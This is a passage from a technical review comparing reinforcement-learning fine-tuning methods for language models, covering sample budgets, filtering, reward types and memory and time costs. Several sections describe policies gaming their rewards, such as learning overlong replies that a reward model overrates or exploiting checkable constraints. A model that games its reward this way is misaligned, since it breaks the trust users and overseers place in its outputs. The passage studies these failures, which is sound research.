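At the other extreme, *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained three models using GRPO with only two responses per prompt. With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO and RLOO then give the same advantages. If exactly one response is correct, it gets 1 and the other gets −1; otherwise both get 0. The results are therefore relevant to both algorithms, apart from differences in clipping, length averaging and the KL penalty.

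The runs with two responses per prompt ($G = 2$) used 150,000 responses in total, compared with 1.2 million for the runs with 16. They retained 98.1% of the larger groups' performance in 21% of the training time. The 98.1% figure includes what the models could do before training, so it overstates the small groups' share of the improvement. Averaged over all five training runs and five benchmarks, accuracy was 22.4% before training, 38.3% after training with $G = 2$ and 39.4% with $G = 16$, which means small groups achieved about 94% of the improvement.

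Wu and colleagues argue that more prompts can make up for smaller groups, because the total number of responses determines the noise. This ignores that smaller groups also make the baseline noisier. In the model above, the factor $G/(G-1)$ is 2 at $G = 2$, so the $\sigma^2$ term is twice as large as it would be with an exact baseline. Their main experiment doesn't test the argument, because the two settings used unequal numbers of responses. It shows that the extra million responses improved accuracy little.

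### Better baseline or more training data?

Sampling more responses per prompt gives the algorithm both a better baseline and more text to learn from. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the logic-puzzle study, separated these two effects in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They trained three small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH, using 32 prompts per update. In one version, they generated eight responses to each prompt and used them all to compute GRPO's advantages, but trained only on the first. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

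| Model and dataset | One response, raw reward | Eight generated, one trained on | Eight generated, eight trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 45 | 48 | 56 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 46 | 56 | 64 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 60 | 65 | 71 |
| Qwen, MATH | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Llama, MATH | 27 | 31 | 33 |
| OLMo, MATH | 19 | 19 | 21 |

Using GRPO's advantage instead of the raw reward added about 4 points on average. Also training on the other seven responses added another 5, without generating any more responses. More than half of the total gain came from this extra training data. The models were small, and the result could differ for larger ones, but it shows why a group method's lead over a single-response method isn't due only to its baseline.

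Another experiment by Xie and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that the total number of responses is what matters. At 256 responses per update, 32 prompts with eight responses each beat 256 prompts with one response each by 1 to 16 points. But in five of the six cases, the run with 256 prompts scored within 2 points of a run with one response to each of 32 prompts, so using eight times as many prompts per update made almost no difference.

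This result would be surprising if the runs made equal numbers of updates, but less so if they made equal numbers of passes through the dataset, because the run with 256 prompts would then have made only an eighth as many updates. The fixed learning rate of $10^{-6}$ may also have hurt that run's performance. Without knowing which budget the runs shared, we can't treat this as strong evidence for groups of eight.

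### Filtering and the responses it hides

GRPO and RLOO learn nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out that with eight responses per question, the whole group can be wasted on a hard question, while an easy question gets more responses than it needs.

Some training code drops uniform groups, and some also generates replacements until the batch is full. In GRPO without a KL penalty or entropy bonus, dropping a group without replacing it only rescales the gradient. Replacing it gives the policy more useful data but requires generating more responses, and a count of only the retained responses leaves out this extra generation. The table shows how many responses the policy must generate for each one retained.

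| Success rate on the prompt | $G = 2$ | $G = 4$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

With filtering at $G = 8$, a batch made up of prompts with a 5% success rate requires generating three times as many responses as it contains. Smaller groups require even more extra generation, which affects comparisons of group sizes. But the share of responses kept overstates the efficiency of large groups. Without filtering, RLOO's average gradient is the same at every $G$, so a group of 16 with one correct response doesn't provide 16 responses' worth of good training signal.

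Li and colleagues limited the uncounted computation by removing problems that the model always or never solved and favouring those it solved about half the time. Finding those problems also required generating responses, which their curves don't include. In Lian's Countdown experiments, DAPO's filter increased computation per step by more than 25% without improving accuracy.

Filtering can also account for gains that researchers attribute to an algorithm's advantage formula. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) reports that RAFT, which trains only on responses with positive rewards, was competitive with GRPO and PPO. RAFT has no group baseline and doesn't divide by a standard deviation, but like GRPO, it ignores prompts on which every response fails.

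If all the responses to a prompt are wrong, REINFORCE with negative rewards for wrong answers makes each of them less likely but has no correct response to reinforce. GRPO avoids these updates, and RAFT's results suggest that this is part of why GRPO outperforms this form of REINFORCE. The results do not isolate the effect, because RAFT also drops the wrong responses to prompts that the policy sometimes solves.

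Xiong and colleagues also propose Reinforce-Rej, which drops prompts whose sampled responses are all wrong or all correct, but keeps the wrong responses to the remaining prompts. They report that it makes training more stable and gives better results for a given KL divergence. PPO can use filtered prompts too, as Open-Reasoner-Zero did, so any difference between filtered GRPO and unfiltered PPO may come from the choice of prompts as well as the algorithm.

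### Which published leads could come from extra samples

The sample counts differ in several of the main comparisons. The table covers those in which extra samples could change the interpretation.

| Reported lead | Difference in samples | What extra samples could explain |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO over PPO, Ahmadian and colleagues | Two or four responses per prompt for RLOO, one for PPO | Up to 7.2 of 10.3 points on TL;DR and 8.8 of 32.1 on HH with Llama |
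| ReMax over PPO, ReMax study | One extra greedy response per prompt for ReMax | All 3.1 points |
| VinePPO over PPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues | Extra continuations for VinePPO | Possibly all 1.2–4.9 points |
| PPO over RLOO and GRPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues | Equal numbers of responses trained on | None |
| PPO over GRPO at small batch sizes, Wei and colleagues | Equal responses per update, but more prompts and critic pretraining for PPO | Part of the lead |
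| $G = 4$ over $G = 2$, Lian | Twice as many responses per prompt | Possibly all |

The figures for RLOO are upper limits because they assume that all of its gain over REINFORCE with a moving average came from extra training data. That could be true only if each RLOO update used more responses than the other algorithms' updates. If the total batch size was the same, the gain came from RLOO's better baseline. ReMax's lead over PPO was already small enough to be due to chance, and PPO could have trained on twice as many responses for the same amount of generation.

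VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in less time than PPO did, despite its extra samples. A fair comparison should therefore test whether PPO could have improved as much as VinePPO given the same training time.

In the terminal experiments by Wei and colleagues, a batch of 128 attempts covered 128 tasks for PPO but only eight for GRPO. If gradients vary a lot between tasks, GRPO might have narrowed PPO's lead on the same budget by using smaller groups and covering more tasks per batch.

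## Learned reward models and verifiable rewards

Experiments on dialogue and summarisation usually use a learned reward model, while those on mathematics, code and puzzles usually use a verifiable reward. If PPO suited one kind of reward and critic-free methods the other, that would explain many of the contradictory rankings. The table sorts the main results by type of reward.

| Reward | Critic-free method ahead | About level | PPO ahead |
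|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | RLOO, Ahmadian and colleagues | ReMax study; separate PPO and RLOO projects on TL;DR | None |
| Verifiable reward | GRPO, DeepSeek's test at $\lambda = 0.95$ | DeepSeek's test at $\lambda = 1$; both Countdown studies | VinePPO study; logic puzzles; VC-PPO and VAPO; Wei and colleagues at small batch sizes |

PPO's clear wins all come from experiments with verifiable rewards. But rankings also disagree among experiments with the same type of reward, so reward type cannot fully explain the differences. The only clear win for a critic-free method with a learned reward model comes from a study in which one PPO run probably failed. Several of PPO's wins came after researchers had repaired the critic or searched widely over settings, and Ahmadian and colleagues did neither.

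### What changes along with the reward

Moving from a preference model to an answer check usually changes at least four things.

| | Usual alignment study | Usual reasoning study | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Continuous | 0 or 1 | Terminal tasks can give partial credit |
| Response length | Tens or hundreds of tokens | Hundreds or thousands | Solutions to GSM8K problems are short |
| Critic's starting weights | Often the reward model | Often the policy | The PPO runs that collapsed on long reasoning started from a reward model |
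| Meaning of a high score | People would probably prefer the response | The answer passed a check | *DeepSeekMath* scored mathematics with a learned model |

The exceptions show that researchers could vary each of these separately. Even "verifiable" and "learned" can overlap. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines a verifiable reward as a whole number from 0 to $K$ that a program computes. In one of its examples, an image passes if its CLIP similarity exceeds a threshold. This pass-or-fail reward depends on a learned model, because CLIP is a neural network that matches images to text.

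PPO should have an advantage in alignment studies because of how its critic is initialised. If a reward model supplies the reward, a critic copied from it already predicts the right score at the last token. If a rule supplies a reward of 0 or 1, the same critic may start on the wrong scale, since reward models can output values such as −5 or 7. In the first table, however, PPO did better with verifiable rewards.

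### How the scores affect each method

GRPO can magnify tiny differences between continuous scores. For two responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1, the same as for rewards of 0 and 1, whereas RLOO gives −0.01 and 0.01.

Such a small difference may be mostly error. Suppose one response's true reward is 0.01 higher than another's, and the reward model's errors on the two are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward model ranks the worse response higher about 47% of the time, and GRPO then makes a full-sized update in the wrong direction. RLOO's update is also wrong in those cases, but it is small compared with the updates from pairs that differ clearly.

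The same magnification can be useful when the answer check is accurate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that removing the division may be harmful if learning from problems with only one correct response matters. A lone correct answer to a hard problem is informative, while a score only 0.01 above the rest may not be.

Pass-or-fail rewards also limit how much dividing by the group standard deviation can magnify an update, while continuous scores do not. In the five-action Pendulum task of Wei and colleagues, the 95th percentile of group standard deviations grew to 300,000 times the 5th percentile, yet the division did not lower the final score. Training nearly solved that task even with the smallest batches, so badly weighted updates did little harm. A wide spread of standard deviations therefore makes harm possible but not certain.

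*GOPO* (2026) goes further than GRPO by discarding score sizes and computing advantages from each response's rank within the group. It argues that reward models' rankings are more reliable than the distances between their scores, because the models learn from pairwise preferences. For example, four responses might score 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and −3.00. The last column uses evenly spaced ranks, scaled to the same standard deviation as GRPO's advantages.

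| Score | GRPO advantage | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 0.58 | 1.34 |
| 2.00 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 1.99 | 0.57 | −0.45 |
| −3.00 | −1.73 | −1.34 |

GRPO gives the top three responses nearly equal advantages because the bad one inflates the standard deviation. Ranks separate them sharply, although their rewards differ by only 0.01. *GOPO* reports consistently better results with ranks than with GRPO across tasks, model sizes and reward models, which suggests that magnifying small differences is not always harmful. The paper also finds that ranks usually produce larger gradients and move the policy away from the reference model faster. Some of the gain may therefore come from larger steps, which a higher learning rate might also have given GRPO.

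GRPO and RLOO learn nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, which almost never happens with a learned reward model. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, a correctness check scores them equally and the group has no effect on training. A learned reward model still scores some of the wrong answers higher than others, and GRPO trains on those differences as strongly as in any other group. This helps if the higher-scoring answers are closer to correct, and does harm if they only look more convincing.

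ReMax should benefit more from learned scores, because its greedy baseline is then not limited to 0 or 1. No study found so far trains ReMax alongside the other three methods on pass-or-fail rewards, so its expected weakness there is untested.

PPO's critic learns from many responses, so it can average out random errors in the reward but not systematic ones. If a reward model overrates long replies, an accurate critic learns to predict the inflated scores, and PPO credits the tokens that make a reply longer.

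### Why more reward can produce a worse model

A reward model's score is a proxy for what people want. Early in training, changes that raise the score usually improve the responses too. Later, the easiest way to raise the score may be to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

In an invented example, let $d$ be the policy's distance from its starting point. The reward-model score rises by $2d$, while true quality changes by $2d - d^2/2$, which peaks at $d = 2$. Two algorithms follow the same path, but one moves 50% faster.

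| | Distance | Gain in reward-model score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower method, halfway through | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Faster method, halfway through | 1.5 | 3 | 1.88 |
| Slower method, at the end | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Faster method, at the end | 3 | 6 | 1.50 |

The faster method has the higher proxy reward throughout training. Its model is better halfway through but worse at the end. Stopping it earlier would remove the difference, so its lower final quality is weak evidence about the algorithm itself. This is another reason to compare algorithms at several KL levels or several points in training.

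Reward models can also make training slow, even when they rank responses perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model places the responses that the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

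The proof assumes exact gradients, so it leaves out sampling noise, which is where the baselines of PPO, RLOO and ReMax make their difference.

The result also applies to answer checks. A pass-or-fail reward has variance $p(1-p)$ on a prompt with success rate $p$. The variance is 0.25 if the policy solves each prompt half the time and 0.0099 if it solves each prompt 1% of the time. Other things being equal, the minimum time is about 2.9 times as long in the second case, even if the check makes no mistakes. GRPO partly counteracts this by rescaling every group with mixed results.

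To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A strong public reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for true human preferences. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses already in the dataset. They also built a sixth that ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave the responses similar scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring variance.

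| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, scores close together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

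The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the ArmoRM score more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the less accurate models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The exact values mean little because they cover only a handful of reward models, including one built to be extreme.

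In a separate test with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward. Because it was inaccurate, those gains did not lead to the highest true reward. The best reward model also changed with the starting policy.

Sharing one reward model between algorithms makes their training rewards comparable, but these results suggest that the model may not be equally accurate on every policy's responses. In the table, the reward model trained only on the dataset's responses was 76.2% accurate on those responses and 58.7% accurate on the policy's. If PPO and RLOO drift towards different kinds of response, the same reward model could score one policy's responses much more accurately than the other's. Reporting its accuracy on each trained policy's responses would show whether this happened.

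Policies can exploit verifiable rewards too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes these rewards as harder to exploit than learned ones, but cites earlier work in which policies exploited checkable constraints when the KL penalty was weak. Policies can also overfit even when the check is correct. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained on 30 questions from the 2024 AIME. GRPO reached 95% on those questions and 0% on the 2025 competition.

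### Studies that come close to crossing reward and algorithm

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, ran PPO and GRPO with both a learned reward model and a rule-based reward, but changed the task along with the reward. Their method, VRPO, adds training losses to PPO's critic that are meant to make it filter out noise in the reward.

In the learned-reward experiment, models were trained with PPO and GRPO on multi-turn customer-service dialogues and scored through conversations with GPT-4o. The starting model scored 85.87%. PPO ended at 40.13% and GRPO at 36.17%, as both learned to write much longer replies that the reward model overrated. The 4-point gap shows only which run had collapsed further by the end. Having a critic did not keep PPO from collapsing under a flawed reward model.

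For the rule-based reward, Zhu and colleagues trained on mathematics and science questions whose labels were sometimes wrong. For each mathematics question, they sampled five answers from the original model and used an answer as the label if at least three of the five samples gave it. The table gives average accuracy (%) on seven benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.37 | 34.64 |
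| GRPO | 14.41 | 35.19 |
| PPO | 20.60 | 34.55 |
| REINFORCE++ | 18.59 | 36.60 |
| Dr. GRPO | 23.65 | 36.59 |
| VRPO | 25.08 | 38.14 |

PPO beat GRPO by 6.2 points with the weaker model and trailed by 0.6 with the stronger one. Both comparisons used the same type of reward, so changing the starting model (and the labels it generated) was enough to remove PPO's lead.

Dr. GRPO, which has no critic, beat ordinary PPO by 3.1 and 2.0 points, although Zhu and colleagues argue that a strong critic is essential when rewards are noisy. It also beat GRPO by 9.2 points on the weaker model, so the missing critic cannot explain GRPO's poor result there. Since Dr. GRPO's advantage is RLOO's multiplied by a constant, RLOO might also have done well.

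GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have increased the damage from wrong labels, because a rare correct answer gets a large negative advantage when most of the policy's answers match a wrong label. But with eight responses per prompt, the division can raise the relative weight of such a group by at most about 50%, which seems too little to explain a 9-point gap. GRPO's division by response length, or an unlucky run, could also have contributed.

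Hu and colleagues (not the Open-Reasoner-Zero team) also used both types of reward, but with different sets of algorithms. For the learned reward, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. They tested the fine-tuned Llama model on Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
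|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1, plus the greedy response | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

This experiment trains ReMax, RLOO and GRPO side by side, which the original ReMax study did not do. Their scores span only 2.2 points and have no error margins, so they don't establish a ranking. They do give some evidence against two predictions. GRPO did no worse than RLOO, even though its division by the standard deviation should be riskier with continuous scores. ReMax did about as well as RLOO while training on one response per prompt instead of four.

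Hu and colleagues suggest that GRPO was exploiting the reward model, because its reward and its KL divergence from the reference model both rose quickly. The rapid rise in KL is a warning sign, but GRPO also had the highest benchmark score, so the final results do not show that any exploitation made it perform worse.

They tested PPO with verifiable rewards on a different task, in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to solve mathematics problems with Python. GRPO averaged 22.58% and PPO 21.85%. A version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts the group's average reward did best, with 24.10%. They did not run PPO on the preference task, so these results cannot show whether the reward type changes how PPO compares with GRPO.

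*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) has a more suitable design. It trains an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model with PPO and GRPO, each with a plain correctness reward and with one that also accounts for verifiability. Each pair of runs uses the same starting model, data and optimizer settings, but the GRPO run with the second reward also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the reward is not the only change. The design also doesn't compare a preference model with an answer check.

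### The missing experiment

No study found so far runs PPO and a critic-free method under both reward types with everything else fixed. Mathematics would be a good setting for one, because researchers can check the answers and also train a reward model to predict which answers people or a checker would favour. Every run would use the same starting policy, prompts, length limit, number of generated responses and KL treatment, with four versions of the reward:

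| Reward | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Answer check, 0 or 1 | Reference case |
| Answer check with some results flipped at random | Random errors |
| Learned score, converted to 0 or 1 by a threshold | Errors that a policy can exploit |
| The same learned score, left continuous | Continuous scores |

The flipped check should make errors as often as the thresholded model does on the starting policy's responses. A difference in results between those two versions would then suggest that it matters whether errors are systematic, as well as how often they occur. PPO's critic should start from the policy in all four cases, and extra runs should start it from the reward model. An accurate answer check on new problems should give the final score for every run, whichever reward the policy trained on.

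The quantity of interest is how much PPO's lead changes with the reward. With $S$ for the final score, the comparison with RLOO is

$$\big(S_{\text{PPO, learned}} - S_{\text{RLOO, learned}}\big) - \big(S_{\text{PPO, check}} - S_{\text{RLOO, check}}\big).$$

A value near zero would mean that the reward type does not affect the ranking, even if it greatly changes both methods' scores. If each average score has an independent standard error of 1 point, this quantity has a standard error of 2 points, compared with 1.4 for a simple difference between two methods. Matching that precision would take twice as many training runs for each combination of method and reward.

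## Memory, throughput and wall-clock time

PPO's critic is a second trained network that takes up almost half the memory a standard run needs for its models. Dropping it saves that memory, but the effect on training time is much less predictable. PPO spends extra time training the critic, but it can learn from one response per prompt, while RLOO and GRPO need several.

### The memory arithmetic

With the usual Adam optimizer and 16-bit weights, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB if it is trained and 14 GB if it is frozen. PPO with a policy, critic, reference model and reward model of this size needs

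$$112 + 112 + 14 + 14 = 252 \text{ GB}.$$

RLOO, ReMax and GRPO do not use a critic, which cuts the total by 44%, to 140 GB. The saving depends on the other models in the run and the kind of critic.

| Setup with a 7B policy | With critic | Without critic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model and reward model | 252 GB | 140 GB | 44% |
| Answer check and no KL penalty, so neither model | 224 GB | 112 GB | 50% |
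| Both models, critic with 1.5B parameters | 164 GB | 140 GB | 15% |
| Adapters, separate 7B critic | 43 GB | 29 GB | 34% |
| Adapters, critic as a small head on the policy | 29 GB | 29 GB | Almost none |

Adapters are small sets of added weights that training adjusts while the original model stays frozen. The last two rows assume that each adapter has 40 million trained parameters, which take 0.64 GB, and that the reference model reuses the policy's frozen weights.

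The arithmetic omits activations (the intermediate results that a network stores during training) and the cache that a model keeps while it generates text. For Llama-2-7B, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, so 64 responses of 1,000 tokens need about 34 GB. Methods with and without a critic both need this cache, so dropping the critic saves a smaller percentage of the total. If generation and activations add 100 GB to each total, the saving falls from 44% to 32%.

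Sharding splits the models across several GPUs, which reduces the memory needed on each GPU but not the total. PPO's 252 GB becomes 31.5 GB per GPU when split across eight. Offloading moves data to the computer's main memory, which frees GPU memory but slows training because the data must be copied back and forth.

### ReMax's savings on Llama-2-7B

When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 80 GB A800 GPUs in the 2023 ReMax study, ReMax used 46% less GPU memory than PPO, close to the saving estimated above. They attribute 46% of PPO's memory to the critic, including its activations, and 4% to the reward model, while the arithmetic gives 44% and 6%.

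ReMax also ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO, but the lead would probably be smaller on GPUs with enough memory for both methods. On these GPUs, ReMax could train the model without offloading its optimizer data, which slows training, but PPO could not. The critic's memory can determine whether offloading is needed. On four 80 GB GPUs, for example, PPO's 252 GB would leave 17 GB per GPU for activations and generation, compared with 45 GB for ReMax, which has no critic. Li and colleagues add that ReMax can use the freed memory for larger batches, which also raises its speed.

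ReMax finished sooner than PPO even though it generated twice as many responses, counting its greedy ones. This was possible because the responses in the study were short.

### Why the critic's share of the time shrinks

Let $a$ be the time needed to generate a response and $u$ the time needed to train the policy on it. Training a critic as large as the policy also takes about $u$. If we ignore scoring time, each response used for training takes $a + 2u$ under PPO, $a + u$ under RLOO or GRPO, and $2a + u$ under ReMax. The table gives these times in units of $u$.

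| Generation time $a$ | PPO | RLOO or GRPO | ReMax | Critic's share of PPO's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 40% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 17% |
| 20 | 22 | 21 | 41 | 5% |

Generation tends to take most of the wall-clock time when responses are long, because a model has to generate tokens one at a time but can train on all of them in parallel. Removing the critic then saves little of the total time.

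In this model, ReMax is faster than PPO only if generating a response takes less time than training the critic on it. To be 1.6 times as fast, ReMax would need $a$ to be less than a fifth of $u$, which is another reason to suspect that offloading or batch size contributed to the published figure. But the model somewhat overestimates ReMax's generation time. In their 2026 batch-size paper, Li and colleagues explain that a GPU generating few responses at once spends much of its time reading the language model's weights from memory. With greedy responses added to the same batch, generation can therefore take less than twice as long.

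Faster processing saves time overall only if the method doesn't need many more responses to reach the same score. When $a = 4u$, dropping the critic lets RLOO process 20% more responses per hour, so RLOO loses its advantage if it needs over 20% more responses than PPO. When $a = 20u$, needing 5% more is enough to lose it. In the terminal experiments by Wei and colleagues, GRPO needed far more estimated GPU-hours than PPO to reach a similar score at small batch sizes, even though it had no critic to train. In the logic-puzzle study, PPO trained much more slowly than REINFORCE++ but reached a higher accuracy.

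### GRPO's longer steps on GLUE

In *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning*, Somayajula, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared PPO and GRPO on five tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. They trained adapters for Llama-2-7B on a single A100 GPU with Hugging Face's TRL library. The table also includes supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers.

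| Method | Average score | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.9 | 4.124 |
| PPO | 84.6 | 4.299 |
| GRPO | 84.9 | 5.155 |

Somayajula and colleagues found that GRPO's steps took 20% longer than PPO's, and they attribute this to generating several responses per prompt. They don't report how many, so we can't tell whether GRPO was slower or faster per response.

They describe GRPO as more memory-efficient but give no memory measurements. The saving was probably small, because their critic was a head attached to the policy's own network, as in the last row of the first table, rather than a second 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO also generated more text, so it could have used more memory at its peak.

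Step times can be misleading. In the same study, PPO's steps took only 4% longer than those of supervised fine-tuning, but Somayajula and colleagues put PPO's total computing time at about 1.32 times as much. If both figures describe the same runs, PPO must have needed about 27% more steps.

### A 5.9-fold speedup with unequal samples

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores rose with training time. Its method, also called SPPO, keeps a critic, but the critic predicts only one value per prompt, the chance that the policy will solve the problem. Every token gets the same advantage, the reward minus this prediction. SPPO therefore has a separate baseline for each prompt, as RLOO does, but needs only one response per prompt.

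The 7B runs used the verl training library on four H100 GPUs, with 512 prompts per step. The published training scripts show that the methods generated very different numbers of responses. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | Responses generated per step | Policy offloaded | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0 | 52.5 |
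| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 512 | Yes | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| ReMax | 1,024 | No | 46.7 | 57.1 |
| RLOO, $G = 5$ | 2,560 | No | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| GRPO, $G = 8$ | 4,096 | Yes | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 512 | Yes | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| SPPO, 1.5B critic | 512 | Yes | – | 58.6 |

Wang and colleagues report that SPPO reached GRPO's best score 5.9 times as fast as GRPO did. Time to a given score is the right measure, but GRPO generated eight times as many responses per step as SPPO, and they did not test it with a smaller batch. They also used the same learning rate for both methods, while Li and colleagues found in batch-size experiments that a larger batch wastes responses unless the learning rate rises with it. A GRPO run with 64 prompts per step and eight responses to each would have matched SPPO's 512 responses per step and might have removed much of SPPO's speed advantage.

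Offloading also slowed only some of the methods. RLOO and ReMax trained on the same GPUs without offloading the policy, so GRPO, which has no critic either, probably didn't need to offload it. PPO had a separate disadvantage because it spent the first 50 of its 200 steps at 7B training only the critic, a warm-up that SPPO didn't have. Because of these differences, the study's time curves don't reliably show the relative speed of the four standard methods.

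Wang and colleagues trained ReMax beside PPO, RLOO and GRPO on pass-or-fail rewards, a comparison missing from the experiments on reward type. At 7B, the three critic-free methods are within 0.5 points of one another in accuracy. ReMax's expected weakness on prompts of medium difficulty does not appear. That may be because the policy nearly always solved or nearly always failed most of the prompts in a sample the researchers checked, and a greedy response is a good baseline for such prompts. The comparison isn't exact, because the RLOO and ReMax scripts included a small KL penalty that the PPO and GRPO scripts lacked.

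Replacing SPPO's 7B critic with a 1.5B one reduced peak memory by 12.8% without hurting accuracy. SPPO's critic predicts a problem's difficulty from the prompt, which is much easier than judging every token of a solution, as ordinary PPO's critic does, so this result does not show that ordinary PPO can use such a small critic.

### Asymmetric PPO and its small critics

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) replaced PPO's full-size critic with two small ones. Their method, AsyPPO, averages the two critics' predictions at every token. Two copies of the same pretrained model learn nearly the same thing from the same data, so averaging their predictions corrects few errors. AsyPPO therefore splits the responses to each prompt between the critics, which makes their predictions differ more.

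AsyPPO also changes the policy update by ignoring the advantages of the 20% of tokens on which the critics' value estimates differ least, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn from them. A separate entropy bonus, which rewards varied token choices, excludes the 20% of tokens on which the estimates differ most.

For a 14B policy, Liu and colleagues report that AsyPPO reduced peak memory by 20% compared with PPO and shortened each training step by about 20 seconds. Its memory use and step time were close to GRPO's. AsyPPO and SPPO both save much less memory than the arithmetic predicts.

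| Change to PPO's critic | Saving by the arithmetic | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it, 7B policy (ReMax) | 44% | 46% |
| 7B to 1.5B, 7B policy (SPPO) | 39% | 12.8% |
| 14B to two of 1.7B, 14B policy (AsyPPO) | 38% | 20% |

The last row assumes that the reported figure is for two 1.7B critics, which the paper suggests but does not state. Longer responses may explain why the last two savings fall short. The SPPO and AsyPPO runs allowed responses of about 8,000 tokens, compared with 256 in the ReMax study, so activations and the generation cache would have taken much more memory. Also, if memory use peaks while the policy is generating text or training, a smaller critic may hardly reduce that peak.

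The 20-second saving is about 2.5% of an AsyPPO step, since the chart of step times covers only 780 to 810 seconds. PPO and GRPO differ by at most 4%. The time model predicts such small differences when generation takes up most of the step.

Methods with equal step times can still use different amounts of hardware. In the 14B runs, the policy used 16 GPUs and the critics used another 16. Liu and colleagues do not report how many GPUs GRPO used, but if it used only the policy's 16, it needed about half as many GPU-hours per step as PPO.

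With the 14B policy, AsyPPO's average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was about 3 points higher than GRPO's. It also beat ordinary PPO by about 3 points with the 8B and 14B policies and by more than 6 with the 4B policy. Its best results came from two 4B critics, for which the calculated memory saving is only 21%. The critics' small size did not cause the accuracy gains, because larger critics did better in the researchers' tests. A single 1.7B critic could guide an 8B policy but failed with the 14B one.

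The comparison with GRPO has two further weaknesses. AsyPPO's settings list one random seed and 32 responses per prompt, but the paper does not report the number of responses for GRPO. AsyPPO's changes to the policy's loss also account for some of its lead. One of these changes, ignoring the tokens on which the critics agreed, raised accuracy by about 6 points in a test with a 4B policy that trained four times on each batch.

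AsyPPO samples 32 responses per prompt, so it loses PPO's main advantage in generation time. It uses $\lambda = 1$, so its critics, like Open-Reasoner-Zero's, could improve on the group's average reward as a baseline only by changing their predictions over the course of a response.

### Which savings carry over to other setups

When PPO would otherwise train a separate critic as large as the policy, a critic-free method saves the memory needed for the critic's weights, gradients and optimizer state, whatever the task or software. This saving is a smaller share of total memory with smaller critics, adapters or longer responses. It matters most when it lets a run fit on the available GPUs without offloading.

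How much time a critic-free method saves depends on the setup. It needs less computation for each response it trains on, but the difference may be only a few per cent when responses are long. Extra responses per prompt, or more training steps, can easily add more time than removing the critic saves.

The most useful speed measurement is the time each method takes to reach a fixed score on the same GPUs, with batch size and learning rate tuned separately for each. This should include critic warm-up and the time spent generating greedy responses and any responses that a filter discards, but not benchmark testing, since researchers can choose how often to run it. Reporting GPU-hours as well would show whether a method saved time only by using more hardware.

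## Random seeds, test-set noise and dependence on the base model

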